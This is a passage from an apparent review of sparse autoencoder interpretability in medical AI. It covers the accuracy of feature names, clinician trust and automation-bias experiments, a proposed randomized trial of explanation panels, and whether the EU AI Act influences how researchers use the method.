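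The choice of encoder greatly affected the explanations. The classifiers had AUCs above 0.86 with all three encoders, but SCOPE's average F1 was 0.50 with one and only 0.27 and 0.22 with the others. So even if a model's diagnoses are accurate, a hospital can't assume that the feature names shown with them are too.

Some errors came from terms with nearly identical directions. The best encoder barely distinguished "clear nucleus" from "corp rond", a type of abnormal skin cell. For head and neck tumours caused by HPV, SCOPE described a pattern like basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Lazard and colleagues intend SCOPE to be used by pathologists looking for ideas to test, who could recognise what the description had in common with HPV-related tumours. The same description could cause confusion if it were printed beside a patient's diagnosis.

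### Known findings and new ones

Most of the feature names a clinician would want to see are familiar concepts, such as pleural effusion or cribriform glands. Peng and colleagues describe in detail the two 2025 evaluations that led Google DeepMind to give SAEs lower priority. Both also tested known concepts, although in language models. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not beat classifiers that used the model's original activity, even when examples were scarce or labels contained errors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than an SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

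Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by pointing out that SAE features come from the model's activity, so they can't contain more information about a concept than that activity does, and in practice they contain less. An SAE can still outperform another method if that method is weak. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAE classifiers beat a simple baseline in one study, but that much of the apparent advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests disappeared once the baseline could also combine information from the whole text.

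Peng and colleagues cite newer work with more positive results for known concepts, especially when cost matters. But in a 2026 benchmark covered by the survey, the SAE method scored only 42.3 at controlling which language a model writes in, compared with 84.5 for a simpler direction calculated from the model's activity. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

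A hospital that wants a screen to display "pleural effusion" whenever there is fluid around the lung would do better to start with a classifier trained on labelled X-rays. The hospital could measure how often the label was right without first interpreting a feature. But the label would be a second finding about the patient and wouldn't explain why another model had diagnosed heart failure.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are much more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. They propose using SAEs to find unexpected predictors of health outcomes and misleading correlations in existing models. Lamsiyah and colleagues also think SAEs are most worthwhile when researchers need a reusable list of features for exploring many questions.

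A developer who checks ten suspected confounders and finds nine harmless has lost some time but may still have found a serious fault. A clinician who reads ten reasons, nine of them wrong, has no comparable way to tell which one is right. A feature name also has to be familiar to mean anything to a clinician during an appointment. Explanations for clinicians will therefore mostly use known concepts, for which the case for using an SAE is weakest.

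## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An accurate feature name may still not help the clinician who reads it. Researchers have asked clinicians what they want from explanations and how much they trust tools that provide them, and have measured how often clinicians reach the right answer with those tools. The results often conflict. They also come from earlier kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps, boxes drawn on an X-ray and lists of risk factors, so they can only suggest how SAE features would affect clinicians' decisions.

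### What radiologists ask for

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 doctors training in radiology at one university's hospitals. Forty-two of the 46 said explainability was necessary for trusting a machine-learning model.

But in their other answers, most said they might still use a model without explanations if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging a model's output, they looked first at its performance, then its confidence, then its explanations. Most also wanted evidence from other hospitals (78%) and from prospective tests, which follow new patients instead of using old records (74%). A company that considered only the 42 out of 46 might build an explanation panel when its customers would rather see results from a second hospital.

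When asked what makes a model explainable, 86% of senior radiologists and 70% of residents chose a focus on relevant image features, while 79% and 65% chose heatmaps. The most popular answer is as much about the model as the display, so a panel of well-named SAE features would not be enough to satisfy it. If the panel correctly listed "scanner tint", it would show radiologists that the model was not focusing on relevant features.

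Standard scoring terms, such as those from BI-RADS, appealed to 86% of the senior radiologists and none of the residents. BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. The gap is so large that the two groups may have understood the question differently. The least popular option, at 33%, was a counterfactual, which shows what change would alter the model's answer. That result is discouraging for the use of edited images like those Qin and colleagues made from SAE features.

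Biased training data worried 86% of the senior radiologists. Only half of them thought an explainable model would be better at revealing the bias, and the other half weren't sure.

### Trust that comes from checking

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how 16 clinicians in China used AICare. The tool predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on dialysis, and the risk of preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots a patient's risk over time, lists the measurements that most influenced the prediction, and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients using AICare and five using an ordinary summary of the records.

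The clinicians gave AICare an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. In interviews, they said they built trust by testing the tool against their own judgement, which one chief physician called "a process of verification and comparison". Screen recordings of 12 participants suggest that the senior clinicians did more of this checking. They inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the juniors, although only three of the 12 were junior.

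The doctors mostly checked whether AICare's reasons made medical sense. One said its emphasis on sodium and the hormone PTH "opened up my thinking". Another lost trust when it gave a high rank to cystatin C, a blood marker she thought mattered little in that context. A third objected when the language model flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none.

But these checks test only whether an explanation is plausible. If AICare's model did rely on cystatin C, the list that made a doctor lose trust in the tool was accurate. Removing cystatin C from the screen would have made the tool look better without changing its predictions.

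Clinicians' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare (p = 0.018). Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy with and without AICare for only eight clinicians, all from one kidney department. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (p = 0.619), or from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40. It rose from 56% to 80% among the five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors, a drop of only two answers. The experiment is too small to show whether AICare improves decisions. It also compares the whole tool with no AI, so even a clear improvement could have come from its predictions rather than its explanations.

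Studies of other explanation tools have had mixed results on whether explanations increase clinicians' trust. According to *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 review, four of seven medical imaging studies found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested whether clinicians trust an AI more when its reasons match their own. In cases where clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in reasons was only 0.087 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15).

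Clinicians' trust can also move in the opposite direction from accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit in its title, yet clinicians rated their trust in a display of each feature's contribution at 4.62, below the 4.95 they gave the Centor score, a standard checklist for sore throats. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists staging cancer placed most trust in the explanation closest to their own reasoning, but a different one helped them verify individual lesions. A hospital that chose between these displays by asking doctors which they trusted could easily pick the wrong one.

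### When the model is wrong

Clinicians need an explanation most when the model has made a mistake, because accepting its advice then does harm. Experiments on automation bias show how large this harm can be. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

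When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A good product should be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't predict how many mistakes would happen in a clinic, but they do show that experience protects only partially against wrong suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a guide for sonographers, reports similar problems elsewhere. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed bad advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable, and a pathology assistant that helped overall still misled its users on hard cases.

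If explanations help clinicians notice mistakes, they should reduce this harm. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

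Each participant saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's. A random half (226 people) also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how accuracy changed with AI.

| Predictions | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
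|---|---|---|
| Standard model | No | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | No | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model | Yes | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations might have undone almost two-thirds of the model's harm or added to it. The best estimate is that they undid about a fifth, which would still leave clinicians doing much worse than with no AI.

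The explanations had even shown the problem, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician looking at highlighted bones has to work out what the model detected there and why it shouldn't matter to a lung diagnosis. An SAE feature labeled "low bone density" would be much harder to overlook, which may be the best reason to hope that SAE features will do better than heatmaps.

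That hope depends on the feature being named correctly. Automated naming might call it "enlarged heart" even if it is mostly active on elderly patients. The panel would then make a biased diagnosis of heart failure look well supported, and a clinician might be safer with the puzzling heatmap.

### Boxes, examples and faster agreement

The form of an explanation can change what clinicians do without their noticing. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, with boxes around the areas the advice was based on. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which the tool had supposedly matched to the patient's.

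When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was incorrect, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. If every answer is treated as independent, the rough 95% interval for the effect of boxes over typical X-rays runs from a gain of 4 percentage points to a gain of 11 with correct advice, and from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6 with incorrect advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether boxes led to more wrong diagnoses when the advice was incorrect. It also can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none, because every physician saw one.

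Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice more quickly, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But the type of explanation had no clear effect on their confidence or how useful they said the advice was, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in speed.

Three radiologists, not a model, created these explanations, drawing the boxes and choosing the typical X-rays to imitate a good AI system. The results therefore show how physicians respond to well-made explanations, regardless of whether those explanations reflect a model's reasoning. An earlier study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), compared marked-up X-rays with unmarked ones but gave physicians only correct advice, so it couldn't detect any increase in reliance on incorrect advice.

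In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested boxes that came from a model's own calculation. Their network looks for early diabetic eye disease by scoring many small patches of a photograph of the retina and averaging the scores, so a box around a high-scoring patch marks something that raised the final score. Six ophthalmologists graded 60 photographs without AI, 60 with the model's prediction, and 60 with the prediction and the boxes. The team chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them.

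Djoumessi and colleagues report a 17.5% improvement in accuracy on mild disease and about 25% faster screening with the model's support. This is encouraging for explanations that are faithful by design. But three of the six ophthalmologists in the study also co-authored the paper, so the result needs repeating with more readers who had no part in the project.

### Explanations in words

Clinicians see SAE features described in words, so experiments with written explanations are a closer comparison. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses,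 or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than with a diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five diagnoses raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI (−4.0 to 9.0).

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning over a diagnosis alone after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong.

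The results suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

| Form of advice | Both correct | Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
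| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it was a diagnosis alone (30.4% against 30.6%), so this comparison gives no evidence that the reasoning helped them catch errors. They rejected wrong advice far less often when it came as a list of five diagnoses.

When GPT-4 reached the correct diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, at least as often as when its reasoning was sound. The columns contain different patients, so small differences between them mean little, but the radiologists don't seem to have put much weight on whether the explanation was correct. If clinicians treat feature names the same way, a wrong name could reassure them as much as a correct one.

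### No trial with sparse features yet

Searches of arXiv and PubMed for work since 2025 found no trial in which clinicians saw SAE features while making decisions. The radiologist in the SAE-Rad study graded finished reports, and the pathologists in the *Histoscope* study judged whether panels of images showed a single concept.

Recent papers still present sparse autoencoders as a way to meet clinicians' needs. Wesp and colleagues start from the problem that clinicians cannot question or verify a model's embeddings, and Zafeiriou and colleagues write that the tissue evidence behind a grade matters as much for clinical trust and usability as the grade itself. Neither team tested whether clinicians make better decisions after seeing the features.

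### The trial that would be needed

A trial should compare at least three groups of clinicians, all given the same images and model predictions. The first group would get no explanation. The second would see the correct names of the features that contributed most to each prediction. The third would see the same number of names in the same layout, but shuffled so that they belonged to other features. Every group would read some cases where the model was right and some where it was wrong.

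The shuffled names are needed because a panel can affect decisions just by looking scientific. If clinicians do better with true names than with no explanation, the improvement could come from the information in the names, or from clinicians looking at the image for longer when shown any list of medical terms. Shuffled names would have only the second effect.

The shuffling has to be subtle, because a clinician who notices that a panel lists a pacemaker in a patient who plainly doesn't have one may ignore the panel from then on. The false names should fit both the image and the prediction. A panel for a prostate biopsy graded as pattern 4 could list "poorly formed glands" when the grade depended on cribriform glands, provided both were present. Each clinician should also stay in one group throughout, because someone who catches a false name would start to doubt the true ones.

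| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| True names lead to more corrected errors than shuffled names or no names | Clinicians use the content of the names to catch mistakes |
| True and shuffled names both increase agreement with the model, even when it is wrong | Any plausible reason persuades clinicians |
| All three groups perform equally well | The names make little difference to decisions |

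Before the trial, the team should test the true names on hard cases, use only features whose names pass, and check that removing each feature changes the prediction. If the names were as poor as many of those for MAIRA-2's features, the true and shuffled panels would be about equally misleading, and finding no difference between them would provide little evidence about what good names could do.

Some of the model's errors should come from a confounder that appears in the true panel, such as a feature for chest drains. These cases would show whether clinicians can recognise a bad reason when it is accurately labelled. Other errors should come from ordinary misreadings, where the labelled finding is relevant but the model has misread it. A panel might help clinicians catch one kind of error but not the other.

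The researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because the average effect depends on the share of predictions that are wrong. Suppose a panel raises clinicians' accuracy by 2 points when the model is right and lowers it by 8 points when the model is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = +1.0 points. If 30% of the trial's predictions are wrong, as in the later part of the mammogram experiment, the same panel lowers accuracy on average, by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.0 points.

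Such a trial would have to be large. Jabbour and colleagues had 457 participants, and their estimate of the effect of explaining the biased model was still uncertain by about 5 points either way. If answers varied as much as in that study, a trial would need about twice as many for each comparison between two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. Giving each clinician more than three misleading cases would help, but less than recruiting more clinicians, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

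The team should also decide in advance what would count as success. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, recommends planning the evaluation of explanations as strictly as the evaluation of model performance, and testing whether explanations hold up across hospitals and scanners. Here the main measures should be how often clinicians correct the model's mistakes and how often they wrongly reject its correct answers. Trust and confidence ratings are also worth collecting, because they would show whether clinicians can tell when a panel is misleading.

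A first trial could use archived cases with known diagnoses, so the false names would put no patient at risk. A fourth group could see the prediction with a plain warning, such as "less accurate on images from scanner B". If that group corrected as many errors as the group with true names, a hospital would have little reason to pay for the panel.

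## Whether regulation is changing what the method is used for

AI safety researchers began using SAEs to check what a model computes, but many medical papers use them to produce explanations for clinicians. Regulation could be one cause of this shift. Papers on explainable medical AI often cite the EU's AI Act, and researchers who believe the Act requires explanations have good reason to produce them.

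### Three hypotheses

The *display hypothesis* is that regulation pushes companies towards using the method to produce text that users see on a screen. A law requires a company to make its product understandable to users, and a short reason such as "mass in the left breast" looks like an easy way to comply. The simplest way to check whether the reason is good enough is to ask a few radiologists if it makes sense, but this tests only whether it is plausible. Removing features from the model takes more work and changes nothing that users see, so companies can easily drop that test when time or money runs short.

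Regulation could change what sparse autoencoders are used for even if the law doesn't require explanations. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act mostly leave that choice to the company, but a common belief that they require explanations would have the same effect as a requirement.

The *testing hypothesis* is that regulation does the opposite. Rules on risk management, documentation and monitoring call for evidence that an outsider can check, which a removal test produces. For example, an auditor could try to repeat Zafeiriou and colleagues' removal test on their Gleason grading model. A sentence that a pathologist found convincing is much weaker evidence in a technical file. If this is right, stricter rules should lead to more tests of models.

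The null hypothesis is that regulation makes no difference. On this view, researchers cite the AI Act in their introductions because they have to say why explainability matters and the Act is a convenient reason. They would have run the same experiments without it, because their choices depend on which data and models they can get and on what reviewers reward.

The display hypothesis would be less worrying if measurements that take little compute matched the results of removing features, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why they may not. The estimated effect of removing a feature equals a term based on the feature's average activity plus a covariance, which can be positive or negative. A score based on activity alone leaves out the covariance.

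Suppose a feature in a mammogram model has an activation of 1 on half of the images, where each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the risk score, and an activation of 3 on the other half, where each unit subtracts 0.1. Multiplying the average activation (2) by the average effect per unit (+0.1) gives an estimated average effect of +0.2. The actual average effect is zero, because the feature adds 0.3 to half of the scores and subtracts 0.3 from the other half. The difference of −0.2 is the covariance between activation and effect per unit. A panel that listed the most active features would show this one most prominently on the images where it lowers the risk score.

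### Eight papers compared

If regulation affects how researchers use SAEs, papers that cite the law might differ from papers that don't. The table compares eight medical SAE papers from 2024 to 2026. Seven appear in earlier sections. The eighth, *CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025), applies an SAE to images of blood cells. It came from a search that named the AI Act, so including it makes citations of the law look more common than they are. The sample isn't random, and it is far too small to establish causation.

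| Paper | Stated motive | Law cited in introduction | Output and intended reader | Test that changes features in a finished model | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* | Workload, cost and trust | None | Report text for radiologists | Two features edited, with results shown as generated images | One radiologist graded reports |
| Dasdelen and colleagues | Trust and discovery of cell features | AI Act | Feature counts per patient, for blood-cell specialists | None | Experts judged features |
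| Nakka | Clinical adoption | None | Heatmaps and influential features, mainly for developers | Groups of features kept or removed | None reported |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Safety, transparency and trust | None | Feature names and steering results, for model builders | Steering | None reported |
| Renzulli and colleagues | Transparency | None | Feature names, with no particular reader stated | None | None reported |
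| Wesp and colleagues | Doctors' need to justify and document decisions | None | Feature names and image search, for clinicians | None | None reported |
| Witte and colleagues | Reliability across scanners | None | Filtered features, for developers | None (removal came before training) | Co-authors from a pathology institute |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Tissue evidence behind a grade | AI Act | Grades and tissue maps, for pathologists | Removal, compared with random sets | Pathologists' outlines from an existing dataset |

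Three of the eight teams (Nakka, Bouzid and colleagues, and Zafeiriou and colleagues) changed features inside a trained model and measured the effect on its output. Only one of the two papers that cite the AI Act includes such a test.

Even if both papers that cite the law had been among the three with tests, that would have been weak evidence of a link. If citing the law were unrelated to testing, this would still happen about 11% of the time (3 of the 28 possible pairs). Neither paper would be among the three about 36% of the time (10 of 28 pairs).

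The papers show a geographical pattern, but it rests on the same two citations, both from EU teams, one in Munich and one in Piraeus. Three other EU teams, in Turin, Hamburg and Bavaria, don't cite the Act in their introductions, and neither do the three teams led from Britain or the United States. Both papers that cite the Act also acknowledge EU funding. That might make authors more likely to mention EU law, though Zafeiriou and colleagues state that their funders had no part in writing the paper.

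Timing is a bigger obstacle. Showing that regulation changed how medical researchers use SAEs would require knowing how they used SAEs before it, but medical SAE research has no earlier period for comparison. PathAI's first pathology SAE dates from July 2024, a month after the date on the AI Act and three years after the European Commission proposed it. The Act's duties for devices won't apply before August 2028, so any effect so far must come from people preparing for the law or misreading it.

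### What the AI Act does in two papers

*CytoSAE* contains the kind of stock sentence about regulation that the null hypothesis predicts. Dasdelen and colleagues write in their introduction that explainability is critical for trust and "has legal relevance", citing the Act. Their conclusion doesn't mention the law, and none of their experiments depends on it.

Dasdelen and colleagues were mainly interested in biology. They wanted to find out which visible features of cells go with each genetic subtype of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. For each patient, they counted how often each SAE feature was active across images of single blood cells, and they called the list of counts a barcode. A simple classifier that used only the barcodes told four subtypes and healthy donors apart with an F1 score of 0.832, about the same as an earlier deep-learning model.

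The team then compared two subtypes and picked the 50 features most typical of each. Experts recognised 32 of the 50 features as specific to one subtype, but only 10 of the 50 for the other. This tests plausibility, meaning whether a feature matches something experts already know. The other 58 features could be noise or signs of disease that nobody has described yet. Finding undescribed signs would be exciting in a search for new biology, so skipping a removal test here may have little to do with pleasing a regulator.

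The Gleason grading paper is harder to fit into any of the hypotheses. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite the AI Act's emphasis on transparency and human oversight in both their introduction and their discussion. They present their system as giving the pathologist two checks on any slide: a set of maps showing gland shapes, and the change in the grade when someone removes the features behind those maps.

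The removal test becomes part of what the user sees. The display hypothesis predicts that the need to show users something will displace tests of the model, but here the test gained a second use. Learning how far the probability of pattern 4 falls without the cribriform features gives a pathologist a reason to consider, and the number comes from changing the model's input. It is unclear whether pathologists would understand this number, and the team leaves a study with readers for future work.

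The paper isn't strong evidence for the testing hypothesis either. Zafeiriou and colleagues give a scientific reason for their comparison with random sets, and a careful team might well have included it without the AI Act.

An outside auditor would also have trouble repeating the test. The team can't share its trained models because they derive from a pathology encoder whose licence restricts sharing derivatives. The team's code is available only on request. An auditor could train a similar system on the public datasets, but it would not be the system in the paper. Bouzid and colleagues, who cite no law, released their SAE and all of its feature names.

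### Text and tests without the law

SAE-Rad produces more text for users than any other system in the table, and Abdulaal and colleagues make the case for it without mentioning regulation. They start with the workload in Britain's National Health Service, which performs over 43 million radiological procedures a year at a cost of more than £2 billion. Demand for scans more than doubled between 2012 and 2019. A health service short of radiologists has a reason to want automated reports whatever the law requires, and a report has to be readable text.

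SAE-Rad and Mammo-FM are also mixed cases. SAE-Rad edited two features to check their names, and Mammo-FM removes features to choose the sentence that a radiologist reads. Both use an intervention to support a reason given to the user, but neither shows that the reason is correct.

The papers aimed mainly at developers don't rely on the law either. Witte and colleagues wanted predictions that would hold up when a hospital changes its scanner. Nakka writes about clinical adoption, and says in the acknowledgements that the doctors who cared for a close family member inspired the work. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that steering could make a report generator leave out conditions it detects unreliably, or stop it from inventing notes about phone calls to doctors. Their impact statement is about what model builders could do with the features.

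Engineering provides another motive, which does not depend on the AI Act. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that engineers know what each part of an aeroplane does, but nobody knows this for a large neural network. Their tool maps parts of a network to recognisable concepts so that people can search for faults. They use it, for example, to check whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, which tells doctors to look at a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time.

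Testing the model may also be getting easier. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines why medical models that read images and text can change their answer when someone rewords the question. To study one of them, MedGemma, it uses an SAE from a public collection instead of training a new one. The display hypothesis assumes that testing takes much more work than producing readable text. Ready-made SAEs reduce that difference, but a good test still needs suitable images, controls and someone who understands the results.

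A law can influence researchers who don't cite it, because ideas from regulation can reach them through hospitals, funders or other papers. Wesp and colleagues write that physicians must justify their decisions and document their reasoning, which sounds like a legal duty, but they cite no law for it. Renzulli and colleagues wanted to make medical AI more transparent, and they named features without testing whether the model uses them. This is what the display hypothesis predicts, but their paper doesn't mention the law that is supposed to cause it.

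### What interpretability researchers want

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that many findings about the insides of neural networks go unused in medical AI because the people who would rely on them can't certify that they are valid. If so, regulation has had little chance to influence the method, because regulators couldn't use its results.

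Lan and colleagues' main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same behaviour arises in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had been too different to compare. Anyone who had read only one of the first two would have had no reason to doubt it. Lan and colleagues also cite work suggesting that several explanations can match a model's behaviour equally well. If so, a company could submit one correct-looking account of its model, and an auditor could find another.

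They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Guidelines for auditors would grow out of these discussions. They compare this with medicine's GRADE system for rating the certainty of evidence, and with the minimum reporting rules that biologists agreed on for gene-activity experiments.

Lan and colleagues list some faults that auditors should look for, and the papers in the table avoid different ones:

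| Fault | Suggested check | A paper that does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation fails on new data | Test on altered inputs and unfamiliar data | Witte and colleagues use four unfamiliar kinds of preparation or scan |
| The authors show only examples that work | Report results for random or complete samples | Bouzid and colleagues score nearly every feature |
| The method finds patterns in anything | Run it on a random model | Wesp and colleagues use a copy with random weights |
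| A correlation stands in for a cause | Change the model and measure the result | Zafeiriou and colleagues remove features |

For SAEs, Lan and colleagues recommend checking whether a feature fails to activate on cases that its name covers, much as Tian and colleagues did for a small language model.

They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The warning applies to the testing hypothesis, because a rule that required "a removal test" would encourage companies to run the easiest one. Nakka's test would satisfy such a rule, even without a comparison with other features. Regulation could then lead to more tests without anyone learning much more about the models.

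Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it helps someone make a better decision. They write that clinicians "need feature-level rationales to justify diagnoses", while policymakers rely on summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance. A developer who followed this advice might build a panel that shows clinicians these rationales and write a compliance summary for the regulator, without testing whether the rationales are faithful to the model.

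But Orgad and colleagues also ask for evidence that an insight works in practice, and they suggest that compliance requirements may push developers to fix problems, which is close to the testing hypothesis. They give no example of a medical company that repaired a model for this reason. Their paper is not fully independent of the call for audits, because Fazl Barez co-wrote both.

Their account of academic life provides a separate mechanism for the null hypothesis. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. If reviewers accept a list of convincing feature names, researchers have little reason to spend another six months testing them. The result would look just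 like what the display hypothesis predicts, but the pressure would come from journals and conferences.

Orgad and colleagues also point to a practical barrier, which is that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity. A hospital that buys a closed product can read its explanation panel but can't remove a feature to test the explanation, so customers can compare products' panels much more easily than the faithfulness of their explanations. A company might therefore invest in the panel even if no law mentioned explanations. A regulator with access to the model, or the power to demand test results, could give the company a reason to invest in faithfulness instead.

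### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

A better survey would search for medical SAE papers by method and include all of them, whether or not they mention the law. People who hadn't seen the introductions would record which tests each team ran. Suppose 40% of papers that don't cite the law test the model, compared with 60% of those that do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the survey would need about 95 papers of each kind. If only one paper in seven cites the law, as in the table without *CytoSAE*, the survey would have to collect more than 650 papers.

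Comparing successive versions of the same paper would require fewer papers. If a revision adds a sentence about the AI Act but leaves the experiments unchanged, the sentence probably doesn't reflect a change in how the method is used. If a reviewer asks about compliance, adding a removal test in response would support the testing hypothesis, while adding only a panel of feature names would support the display hypothesis.

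Changes in the law could provide a cleaner comparison. If the EU moves medical devices out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules while credit-scoring and recruitment systems remain under them, researchers could compare how SAE work changes in medicine and in those other fields. Under the display hypothesis, medical teams should lose interest in explanation panels faster than the others. Under the null hypothesis, the two groups should change at about the same rate.

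The American exemption from device law for decision-support software favours products that explain their output, but it excludes software that analyses images. If the display hypothesis is right, products that process text should therefore have more explanation screens and fewer tests of the model than products that process images. Text is also easier to explain than images, which could contribute to the gap, so researchers should compare its size with that in Europe, where device law has no equivalent exemption.

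Regulation's strongest effects may not appear in research papers, because the duties fall on companies. None of the eight introductions describes a device submission. A company could include SAE results in its technical file without outsiders learning of it, since officials must keep confidential material secret. A notified body could publish counts, such as how many files contain a removal test and how many products display reasons to users. The FDA publishes summaries for many of the devices it authorises. A mention of SAEs there would be informative, but the lack of one would mean little because the summaries omit much of the technical detail.

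The most direct evidence would come from an experiment with developers. Each team would get the same budget and the same mammogram model, which would contain a hidden confounder. Some teams would have to make the output understandable to users, others would have to document foreseeable risks, and others would have no rule. If the display hypothesis is right, teams that must make the output understandable should spend less on testing than teams with no rule, and find the confounder less often. If the testing hypothesis is right, teams that must document risks should find it more often than teams with no rule.

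A company covered by the AI Act's high-risk duties would have to follow both rules. Readable text might crowd out tests when a rule requires only the text, but not when another rule requires the tests.
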